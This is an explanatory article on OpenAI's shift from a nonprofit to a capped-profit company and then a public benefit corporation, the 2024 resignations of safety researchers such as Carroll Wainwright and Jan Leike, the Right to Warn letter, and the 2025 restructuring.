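# OpenAI's shift toward profit as a reason safety researchers gave for leaving

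## What was OpenAI's shift toward profit?

OpenAI, the American artificial intelligence company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory funded by donations. By May 2026 it was valued at $852 billion and was probably heading for a stock market listing, according to the Associated Press report *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (O'Brien, 2026). OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks, benefits all of humanity. In 2024 several of its safety researchers, who worked to study or reduce the harm AI systems could do, resigned and said that profit and products had come to matter more than the mission. Carroll Wainwright was among them.

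Much of what outsiders know about the years before those resignations comes from a lawsuit. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor who now runs a rival company, xAI, sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of betraying its charitable purpose. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026 and failed because Musk had filed too late, so the jury never ruled on the merits. The witnesses testified under oath, but each side's lawyers had chosen them to help its case.

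### Why the founders chose a nonprofit

OpenAI founders Musk, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman did not want Google, or any other company that answered to shareholders, to be the first to build AGI. Google owned DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from legal scholars, nonprofit groups and former OpenAI employees, quotes a 2015 message in which Altman wrote that humanity was almost certainly going to develop AI, so it would be better for someone other than Google to do it first. He imagined a technology that "belongs to the world via some sort of nonprofit", with startup-like pay for the people who built it.

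The case for making OpenAI a nonprofit was that building AGI safely might one day require delaying a release or giving away something valuable, which would be hard for directors who owe investors a return. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) described its goal as benefiting humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It said it would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Backers committed $1 billion, though OpenAI received far less in cash.

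In 2018 OpenAI published a Charter, a short statement of the principles it would follow in pursuing its mission. It defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It said its primary fiduciary duty (an obligation to put someone else's interests before one's own) was to humanity, and promised to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders. OpenAI feared that the final stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It therefore committed to stop competing with a rival project and start helping it if that project was safety-conscious, had compatible values and came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

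It is hard to imagine an ordinary company making that promise to its shareholders. But the Charter also contains a commitment that conflicts with it. OpenAI held that policy and safety advocacy would not be enough, and that to have any influence over how AGI turned out, it had to be at the cutting edge itself, which was getting expensive.

### The argument from capital

In 2017 an OpenAI system beat a top professional at Dota 2, a complicated multiplayer video game. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, told the Oakland jury that this victory started the discussion about forming a for-profit company. He concluded from it that "to make progress in AI, you need a big computer". Musk had reached much the same view. In a 2018 email that O'Brien quotes, he told his co-founders, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." Musk and Altman both wanted to lead the organisation. Musk tried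 to fold it into his car company, Tesla, but the others resisted, and he left the board.

OpenAI (2024) reported that it had raised $137 million in cash donations, less than a third of it from Musk, plus computing credits and discounts. In 2019 it estimated that building AGI would take on the order of $10 billion. Donations had fallen far short of that, and investors would want a return. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Altman argued at the trial that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise the money.

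This looks right about what frontier research costs, and Musk's own email supports it. The dispute is about whether OpenAI's mission requires that research. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, agreed under cross-examination that commercial products needed huge amounts of computing power. But she said that power was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission", in testimony reported by The Mendocino Voice (2026). The Charter partly supports her, because OpenAI would count its mission as fulfilled if its work helped somebody else build beneficial AGI, though the passage about the cutting edge partly supports OpenAI. The capital argument therefore depends on the premise that humanity is better off with OpenAI among the leaders, which financial figures can't settle.

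David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid to testify, accepted that a nonprofit may take on investors but objected to the terms OpenAI agreed to.

### How the capped-profit company worked

In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, which it called a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn money from stakes in it, up to a limit. Anything above the limit belonged to the original nonprofit.

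The nonprofit's board controlled the business. Only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's duty to the Charter came first, even if that cost them some or all of their money.

OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit. As TechCrunch explained at the time, someone who invested $10 million would reach the cap only after making $1 billion. If that stake earned $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion. If it earned $800 million, the investor would keep all of it.

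With a cap of 7 times the investment instead of 100, the same investor would keep $70 million of the $3 billion and the nonprofit would get $2.93 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower caps in later rounds, and apparently did. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post that corrects common misreadings of the scheme, the company negotiated each later cap with the investor, and Altman said in 2021 that the figure was in "single digits now".

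In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI also said that it was working only on new technology, not commercial products, and that it hoped to work out how to earn a return "only once we've created safe AGI". But by 2020, according to OpenAI's later account, it could raise more capital only by showing that its technology could bring in revenue before AGI, so it built its first product.

### Microsoft's money and ChatGPT

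Microsoft became by far the most important backer, putting in $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). Under the first deal it became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling any technology short of AGI. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that this involved no contradiction, because OpenAI could license its work but didn't have to, and would refuse any licence that worked against its mission. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* explains that the nonprofit board also kept the power to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, at which point Microsoft's licences would end.

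Microsoft was not part of the 100-times round. An internal memo of January 2023, which Musk's lawyer produced at the trial, put Microsoft's target return at $92 billion on a cumulative investment of $13 billion, about seven times its money. This cap was to rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025, GeekWire reported, which would take it to about $191 billion after four increases.

Schizer objected that, on his reading of the 2023 agreement, OpenAI had to earn $275 billion to meet all the fixed claims on its profits (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). The nonprofit's fixed claim was $6.08 billion of that, a little over 2 per cent. It would begin to receive the excess only after OpenAI had earned the full $275 billion, and each annual increase for the investors pushed that point further off. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive,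 answered that the return could just as well have been zero, and that no one else had been willing to take the risk.

How bad a bargain this was depends on how much one expects AGI to earn. If OpenAI had paid out a trillion dollars, roughly $725 billion would have gone to the nonprofit, not counting the annual increases. The founders expected AGI to be worth more than any existing company, so the structure made sense given their beliefs. In the more ordinary case where OpenAI became a large software business, the nonprofit's share would have been small and the public would have gotten little.

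ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made the ordinary case look much more likely. By December 2024 more than 300 million people were using it every week, most of them without paying. OpenAI argues that products serve the mission as well as fund it, because they bring the benefits of AI to people now and have taught the company how different safety in the real world is from safety in the lab. That argument is reasonable, but a company with customers, competitors and a partner owed up to $92 billion has reasons to ship quickly that a laboratory of about 100 people did not have.

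### The board dismisses Altman, and he returns

In May 2023, Altman described the safeguards in *Testimony of Sam Altman before the US Senate*: the nonprofit fully controlled the business, most directors were independent and owned no equity, and the principal beneficiary was "humanity, not OpenAI investors". The board tried to use its power six months later.

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors, testified that their concerns were resistance to oversight, lies, and warnings from senior leaders. Safety was also a concern. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, testified that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very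 Interesting Stuff*). The dismissal should therefore not be read as a vote against making money, but it matters here because it showed how much the nonprofit could do when the business disagreed.

The board's legal authority gave it little power in practice. By the next day, Microsoft's lawyers were drawing up papers for a new company, and Nadella offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any other employee who wanted to leave. Staff threatened to leave en masse. Helen Toner, another director who had voted for the dismissal, said that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus" because it made the threat believable. The board had the legal right to stand firm, but it might have been left in control of a company with no staff. Altman was back within days, and two independent directors, including McCauley, resigned.

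Nadella then had a say in who replaced them. He objected to two candidates with ties to Microsoft's competitors and suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who later joined the board. He said that OpenAI had asked for his views and could have ignored them, and that he had proposed mostly business leaders because "I didn't think the challenge was safety." Inside the company, Campbell worried that the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience with safety. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, a survey in the *Harvard Law Review*, takes the episode as a sign that OpenAI may already have drifted far from its initial commitments, although the nonprofit's formal authority had not changed.

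### What "the shift toward profit" can mean

People arguing about OpenAI often talk about different things, partly because its formal structure differs from how it operates in practice. The phrase "shift toward profit" covers at least three changes, and evidence of one may be only weak evidence of the others.

The shift toward profit can mean a change in legal control, which covers who can give the business orders and whose interests they must put first. The arrangement set in 2019 was still in place in mid-2024. OpenAI addresses only legal control when it tells critics that the nonprofit remains in charge, so critics with a different complaint will not be satisfied.

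The shift toward profit can also mean a change in what OpenAI sells and how fast it releases products. By its own account, OpenAI had no products in 2019, released its first in 2020, and released a mass-market chatbot in 2022. People disagree about whether these products funded the company's mission or began to displace it.

It can also mean a change in how the company divides its staff and computing power between products and safety. The 2019 announcement listed three areas of work: capabilities, safety and policy. Campbell testified that during her years there the company became less focused on research and more focused on commercial products. Computing power is scarce even for the richest firms (Nadella said Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI), and chips used to answer ChatGPT's users are not available for safety experiments. Outsiders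 can see very little of this, so employees' accounts matter more as evidence for this change than for the other two.

The changes are connected. The nonprofit board had a duty to step in if products were depriving safety work of resources, and after November 2023 employees had reason to doubt that it would. But by mid-2024 staff were complaining about the push for products and the resources left for safety, and the legal change had not yet happened. News that Altman planned to remove the nonprofit board's control broke only in September 2024, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. The restructuring took until October 2025.

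## What did Carroll Wainwright and others who left in 2024 say about profit?

Of the safety researchers who left OpenAI in 2024 and explained why, Carroll Wainwright came closest to saying he quit over profit. Most of the others complained about related things, such as products, computing power or the people in charge, but reporters often described all of this as a protest against profit.

### Carroll Wainwright

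Wainwright worked on practical alignment (getting today's AI models to act in line with human values) and superalignment (keeping control of models much smarter than people). He was still at OpenAI when Jan Leike resigned in mid-May 2024. *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024) described him as an OpenAI researcher who had worked with Leike for two and a half years, and quoted his view that the company would be "poorer without him". By 4 June he had signed an open letter as a former employee, so he seems to have left within about three weeks of Leike.

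That week he gave an interview to the Spanish news agency EFE, which Primicias ran in Ecuador as *Cambiará el mundo* ("It will change the world"). EFE paraphrased him as saying that he resigned mainly because the company's outlook changed after ChatGPT's enormous success. He said the motives behind the company's everyday actions were now "almost entirely incentives to make a profit" (translated from the Spanish).

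He also said that his reason for leaving was not that he had found anything "terrifying". OpenAI was still researching whether it could build AGI, which he thought might arrive in about five years or might take much longer. He was objecting to the motives of a company that might later build something dangerous.

Wainwright also blamed competition, which only partly fits with his explanation about profit. He told EFE that the big AI companies' problem was the speed that competition forced on them, especially between OpenAI and Google, rather than a lack of safety. Nobody wants a disaster, he said, but that doesn't mean anyone will take the time to prevent one when there is an incentive to beat everybody else. Companies don't race only for money. OpenAI's founders were racing before they had any investors, because they believed the world would be better off if they won. If rivalry is the main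 cause, making OpenAI less profit-seeking would help less than Wainwright's remark about profit suggests.

He complained that OpenAI behaved differently once it had a hit product. He was not objecting to its legal form either. The capped-profit company was more than two years old when he began working with Leike, and OpenAI was already selling a product.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who spent two years at OpenAI, had a more favorable impression. In *Openness on OpenAI* he wrote that he never found a "smoke-filled room" where people laughed at those who took safety seriously, and that the staff he met were "dead serious about the mission". He admitted he had mostly met safety-minded people, and thought it fair to ask whether good intentions can survive bad incentives. I don't think the two accounts conflict very much, because sincere people can work for a company that bases its daily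 decisions on profit.

### Jan Leike and the 20 per cent pledge

Leike's complaint was about resources that OpenAI had publicly promised. OpenAI set up a Superalignment team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever in July 2023 to solve the main technical problems of controlling superintelligent AI within four years. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", where "compute" means computing power. The team planned to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human and then run it on vast amounts of compute, so the plan depended on getting the chips.

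Six people familiar with the team said it never got anything close to 20 per cent of OpenAI's computing power, according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). The team drew on the company's ordinary quarterly budget instead, and when it asked for extra chips between budgets, OpenAI's leaders routinely refused. The team did publish some research, including experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

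Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends partly on what it had promised. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023. The team might have expected 20 units every year, 5 units a year for four years, or 1 or 2 units a year at first with most of the compute in the fourth year. OpenAI could have been on schedule in May 2024 if it meant the last of these. The announcement also said many teams would contribute to the problem, so some of the compute might have gone to other teams. But Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the team, said people had joined because of the pledge, and if OpenAI had intended to keep it, it would presumably have told them what the pledge meant.

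The sources also disagreed about when the shortages began. Five said they got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, in which Sutskever voted against him. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its share of chips. Another source said the team had faced shortages from the start. If so, they began while the old board was still in charge, which looks more like ordinary competition for scarce chips than punishment for Sutskever's vote. All the sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not comment.

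Leike announced his resignation on 14 May 2024 and explained why in a series of posts three days later. *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, a running forum summary, quotes the posts at length. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's "core priorities" for some time. He wanted much more effort spent preparing for the next generations of models, including their security, monitoring and effects on society. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes "struggling for compute", and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" over the past years.

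Leike did not mention profit in these posts. Profit is a natural guess at why a company would favour products, and it is probably part of the reason. But someone could accept OpenAI's case that products serve the mission and still agree with Leike that the balance was wrong. He also had not given up on the company, and ended by telling its employees that he was counting on them to change the culture, as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*.

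Sutskever, who left the same week, said he was leaving for a project that mattered to him personally. He also said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial", so he shouldn't be counted among the critics.

OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team, then about 25 people, and reassigned those who remained. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike that the company needed to "keep elevating" its safety work, and they emphasized rigorous testing of the models it was developing. This was a real disagreement about method, since Leike's team worked on models that did not exist yet. Emphasizing testing is also convenient for a business, because a company has to test a model before selling it anyway, while research on controlling a future superintelligence doesn't help sell anything in the near term.

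### Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance rather than technical safety, joined OpenAI in 2022 and resigned in April 2024. In a public statement on 4 June, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *OpenAI #8*, he wrote that he had joined hoping the company would invest much more in safety research as its systems grew more capable, "but OpenAI never made this pivot". He described this as a hope, not a broken promise. The nearest thing to a promise was Altman's response in 2023, when Kokotajlo urged him to "pivot to safety". Kokotajlo told The New York Times that Altman had claimed to agree but that little changed.

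Profit is a background cause in Kokotajlo's account. In the same statement, he wrote about the industry as a whole, saying that society relies on AI companies to govern themselves while "profit motives and excitement about the technology" push them to move fast. He said he left because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached AGI.

He gave more detail that August in Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). He described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about AGI's risks, and said that the communications and lobbying teams had a growing say in what was fit to publish. He had been thinking of leaving since before November 2023, but the board's defeat "sort of sealed the deal". Next to his remarks, Goldman writes of OpenAI's continuing shift "toward a product and commercial focus", a phrase that is easy to mistake for his.

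Kokotajlo also said that what counts as a reasonable view inside a company depends on what most people there think and on the incentives they are under. He was therefore not surprised that each company concluded that humanity would be better off if that company won the race to AGI. This seems to me a better argument than the claim that OpenAI's leaders simply wanted money, because it doesn't require anyone to be cynical and would explain why Aaronson found so much sincerity. But it is hard to test, because a company that was right to think it should win would reach the same conclusion.

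William Saunders's position on profit is the hardest to determine. He was a research engineer on the alignment team, which later became part of Superalignment, from 2021 until February 2024. That June, he appeared on the Center for Humane Technology's podcast, in the episode *Former OpenAI Engineer William Saunders on Silence, Safety* (2024). The Center introduced an open letter he had signed as accusing AI companies of "prioritizing profits over safety". In the letter, the signatories didn't use those words or explain why any of them had left. The claim that Saunders quit over profit is therefore an inference from how other people described the letter.

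OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful AI models. He and Kokotajlo wrote to the bill's sponsor that summer that the company's complaints "do not seem in good faith". Kokotajlo told Goldman that OpenAI's position in some sense betrayed the plan as of 2022, to make voluntary safety commitments and use them as a template for laws.

### How many safety staff left?

Kokotajlo estimated in August 2024 that nearly half of the roughly 30 people working on AGI safety at OpenAI had left within several months, leaving about 16. Those who left included John Schulman, a co-founder, and Todor Markov, who later joined Wainwright and others in filing a brief in Musk's lawsuit.

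This count comes from one former employee, who had left four months before he gave it. It depends on whom he counted as working on AGI safety, and some Superalignment researchers had moved to other teams where they could do similar work. He also didn't compare the figure with ordinary turnover. If a third of OpenAI's other researchers had left over the same period, it would be much less striking.

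The count also doesn't show why people left. Kokotajlo said he could not speak for all of them, though he suspected that most shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. Hundreds of people had joined the company since ChatGPT's release, many from product, sales and marketing, so the safety researchers' share of the workforce would have shrunk even if none of them had resigned. Fortune (2024) suggested that a clash of cultures between the newcomers and the earlier research and safety staff was behind some of the company's troubles.

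Goldman noted that Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun thought fears of AI as a threat to humanity were overhyped. People who hold that view would see little loss in moving staff from long-term safety to products, and would consider it good management.

### The exit agreements

It was also hard to learn why people left OpenAI in those years because departing employees had to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which forbade them to criticise the company or even admit that the clause existed. If they refused to sign or broke the agreement, OpenAI could take back their vested equity, meaning the stake in the company they had already earned.

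Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he understood that he would lose his equity, about 85 per cent of his family's net worth, within 60 days. The news site Vox published the terms in May 2024. Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was "genuinely embarrassed" and had not known about the provision but should have. Within days, documents leaked to Vox suggested that he and other senior executives had signed papers containing those terms, as Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported. This makes his denial harder to believe, but it doesn't prove that he lied, since a chief executive can sign a document without reading it closely.

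OpenAI then wrote to former employees, telling some that it was releasing them from the clause and others only that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked there in 2017, got his release and then realised that he might still be forbidden to say he had ever been bound by the clause. He wrote back to ask for permission, and OpenAI gave it. Kokotajlo got his equity back.

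The agreements are a reason to be careful with the public record of the departures. Until mid-2024, outsiders could hear criticism mainly from people willing to risk a great deal of money. Others who left quietly may have had the same complaints or none at all, and outsiders could not have told which.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI. Five of these, Wainwright, Kokotajlo, Saunders, Jacob Hilton and Daniel Ziegler, had left the company and signed by name. The other six signed anonymously, and four of them still worked there. The remaining two signatories were Neel Nanda, who worked at Google DeepMind, and Ramana Kumar, a former employee there. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed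 the letter.

The signatories' premise was that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", and they did not believe "bespoke structures of corporate governance" were enough to change this. The best-known such structure was OpenAI's capped-profit company under a nonprofit board. They argued that the companies know a lot about the risks of their systems but have little obligation to share it, so employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. Ordinary whistleblower laws offered little help because they protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks were not yet covered by any law.

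The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four things:

- no agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risk, and no retaliation for such criticism through people's vested equity
- an anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
- a culture of open criticism, in which staff may also raise concerns in public as long as they protect trade secrets
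- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Under the last request, staff should stay free to go public until their company had an adequate anonymous process, which they should then use first.

People could sign the letter without accusing OpenAI of greed. Nanda said that he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employers and had signed partly to show that the letter was not just about OpenAI. Hilton praised the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's written procedure for testing whether its models are dangerous, but said that the company was under great commercial pressure. He added that if it gave the testers too little time, they could complain only to the company itself.

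Some signatories also said they feared retaliation. OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner that spring, reportedly for leaking. He said OpenAI told him he would have got only a warning if he had not shared a memo about poor security with the board. Mowshowitz, who summarised the account, cautioned that it was one side of the story, though OpenAI had not answered it.

### How OpenAI and others responded

OpenAI said it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It also pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a new Safety and Security Committee led by board members and the company's own safety leaders, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). These measures met part of the request for an anonymous process, but the signatories also wanted a route to regulators and an independent body, because they doubted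 that a company with money at stake would judge itself fairly. The dispute was still going on in October 2026, when Koch argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that a new round of firings at OpenAI exposed the risks of self-policing.

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, made the most substantial objection. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that he later led that team. He accepted that whistleblower protections had to exist in some form, but he thought the request about confidential information would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose whatever they judged necessary, and that such disclosures could be dangerous. He argued that AI company leaders had long let employees worry about catastrophe in public on the understanding that the employees kept secrets. If safety researchers broke that understanding, he said, product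 teams would stop inviting them to meetings, and they would lose what influence they had.

Amanda Askell of Anthropic, a rival AI company, replied that this need not happen. Her colleagues had brought her into discussions about product launches knowing that she might delay or stop one. They didn't want to launch something with a serious problem, and they trusted her to be reasonable. I think her example shows that a company can welcome someone who might block a launch from inside, but it doesn't address Achiam's other worry, about people who might publish what they heard in the room. Mowshowitz took a middle position. He thought the request was nothing like carte blanche but still went too far, and that someone who had to break confidentiality in an emergency should do it and accept the consequences.

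Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* also pointed out how little the group had alleged. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in The New York Times' report was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model, in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this at the time. Platformer complained that people who signed such letters failed to connect their general fears to actual products and decisions, though it acknowledged that the agreements they had signed might be the reason.

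That explanation is plausible, and former employees still faced restrictions after OpenAI lifted the ban on criticism. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee whose organisation METR tests AI models, said the threat to her equity had never affected what she said. She thought confidentiality agreements did more to suppress criticism, because they covered anything people had observed inside the company. A former researcher could now say publicly that OpenAI cared too much about profit, but could not safely publish the budgets or rejected chip requests that might show it. The most detailed evidence about the Superalignment team's computing power came from people who would not give their names.

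## Did OpenAI's later restructuring bear out the leavers' fears?

Few of the people who left OpenAI in 2024 complained about its legal form, though the Right to Warn signatories doubted that unusual governance structures could restrain a company with so much money at stake. The restructuring partly bore out that doubt. OpenAI's leaders tried to end the nonprofit's control of the business, and two state attorneys general pressed them into preserving some of that control.

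### The plan to end nonprofit control

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI said it wanted to turn its capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would swap its financial interest for shares and hire staff to run charitable projects in areas like health care, education and science.

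OpenAI again said it was restructuring because it needed capital. It needed more than it had imagined, and investors providing that much wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". They had also set deadlines. Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, reported in April 2025 that OpenAI would have to return $20 billion of a $40 billion funding round if it had not restructured by the end of the year.

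OpenAI also complained that the old structure did not let its board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". The complaint is odd, because OpenAI had designed the 2019 structure to put the mission ahead of those interests. The board could already consider investors whenever that helped the mission, and the structure only stopped it from favouring them at the mission's expense.

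Jan Leike wrote that this was "not what I signed up for", according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024) reported that Miles Brundage, who had led AI policy at OpenAI, worried that a well-funded charity alongside the public benefit corporation would make it easier for the corporation to become a "normal company".

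### The former employees' brief

In April 2025 twelve former employees asked a federal judge to accept an amicus brief (a submission by people who are not parties to a case) in Elon Musk's lawsuit. Most had worked on AI safety, alignment or policy. The twelve included Carroll Wainwright, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Jacob Hilton, who had also signed the Right to Warn letter. Wainwright's complaint in 2024 had been about everyday incentives, so he was raising a new issue in the brief.

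The twelve argued that OpenAI had recruited them by promising nonprofit control. People who worried about AI safety joined because they believed a board with a duty to humanity would make the final decisions, and some turned down Google or Anthropic to do so. The twelve also argued that if shareholders controlled the business, OpenAI could no longer credibly commit to helping a safety-conscious rival that was ahead, as its Charter promised, because shareholders would have every incentive to race ahead instead.

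The claim about recruiting has some independent support. Rose Chan Loui, who runs a centre on nonprofits at UCLA's law school, told Obsolete that emails released in Musk's case showed that recruiting needs had driven the founders' reasoning.

Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, went further in a sworn declaration attached to the brief. He called Sam Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to staff about the exit agreements. He had concluded that the Charter was a "smoke screen" meant to attract idealistic talent while "providing no real check on OpenAI's growth", as Goldman (2025) reported in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*. The 2024 plan does show that OpenAI was willing to give up the safeguard that made the Charter believable, but people who meant the Charter when they wrote it could have changed their minds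 once they faced the costs. Markov worked for a competitor, but he also had a large part of his savings in OpenAI shares and stood to lose money if Musk won.

OpenAI replied that the nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that the mission would stay the same. It added that Anthropic, where some of the twelve now worked, was also a public benefit corporation. This reply did not address the former employees' objection. They feared that the nonprofit would lose power, not that it would close, and Anthropic had not recruited them with a promise of nonprofit control.

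Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused the brief, writing that it contained factual assertions and "does not assist the Court's understanding of the legal issues". She was deciding whether to dismiss parts of the case, and at that stage a judge generally assumes the plaintiff's facts are true and asks whether the law offers a remedy. More facts were therefore of little use to her, and her refusal does not show whether the twelve were right.

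### The letter to the attorneys general

The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, can enforce a charity's purpose on the public's behalf. *Not for Private Gain*, an open letter dated 23 April 2025, asked them to stop the restructuring. Nine former OpenAI employees signed it, five of whom had also signed the brief, according to *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025). Wainwright was not one of the nine.

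The signatories argued that even a fair price would not justify the nonprofit giving up control. A charity must use its assets for its own purpose, they said, and controlling a leading AI company served OpenAI's purpose better than any sum of money could. They compared the plan to a charity for safe nuclear technology selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works.

They also pointed out that the attorneys general would lose their authority over the business. If a PBC neglects its public benefit, only its shareholders can sue, and shareholders usually want it to make more money.

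OpenAI's best reply is that it needs the capital, which assumes that the world needs OpenAI to stay ahead of its rivals. The signatories answered that OpenAI differed from those rivals mainly in its nonprofit's duty to the public, which the plan would remove. OpenAI told Goldman that the nonprofit would be stronger because it would grow with the business.

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI reversed course and said the nonprofit would keep control of the new PBC. It is hard to know how much the letter influenced this decision. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened her review the previous October, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits "engagement and prompting" by her and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, later wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the company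 had made several changes after discussions with the two attorneys general and was better for them.

### The structure of October 2025

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, after making 20 commitments to the attorneys general. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. This table draws on Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), in which the organisers of the April letter compared the new structure with the old one.

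| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's power over the business | Full control | A minority shareholder's | Appoints directors and can overrule the company on safety |
| When the mission outranks profit | Always | Never | On safety and security |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2%, plus all profit above the caps | About 9–19%, by press reports | 26%, plus a possible later award |
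| Who governs AGI | The nonprofit | The company | The company, subject to the nonprofit's safety powers |
| Promise to stop competing and assist | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes, with the rest of the Charter |

When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26 per cent of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation also has a warrant that will give it more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The restructuring removed the profit caps.

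David Schizer's reading of the 2023 Microsoft agreement allows a rough comparison with the old terms. If OpenAI paid out $300 billion in all, the Foundation would get $78 billion under the new structure, compared with about $31 billion under the old one. If OpenAI paid out $1 trillion, the Foundation would get $260 billion instead of roughly $725 billion. The Foundation would get the same amount under either structure if total payouts were around $360 billion. These estimates ignore the warrant, later investors and the annual increases in Microsoft's cap. They suggest that the new structure leaves the Foundation better off if OpenAI becomes an ordinary large company, but worse off if it makes the very large profits the founders had in mind when they set the cap.

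Only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. Shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but shareholders other than the Foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. At the start, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, did not, and a second Foundation director had to leave the company's board within a year. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance". Not For Private Gain replied that if these directors are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to hire and fire them means very little.

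The company's directors must consider only the mission on safety and security issues, but may also weigh shareholders' interests on everything else. The rule does not explicitly treat lobbying as a safety and security issue, an omission that Not For Private Gain criticizes. It is also unclear whether the rule would cover Leike's complaint, since a decision about how many chips to give safety researchers could count as a safety issue or as ordinary budgeting. The rule protects most clearly against the release of a dangerous model, and much less clearly against gradual cuts to safety research.

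The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter chairs, can demand changes to a model or stop its release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Part of the committee's remit was in a September 2024 document that OpenAI had not published.

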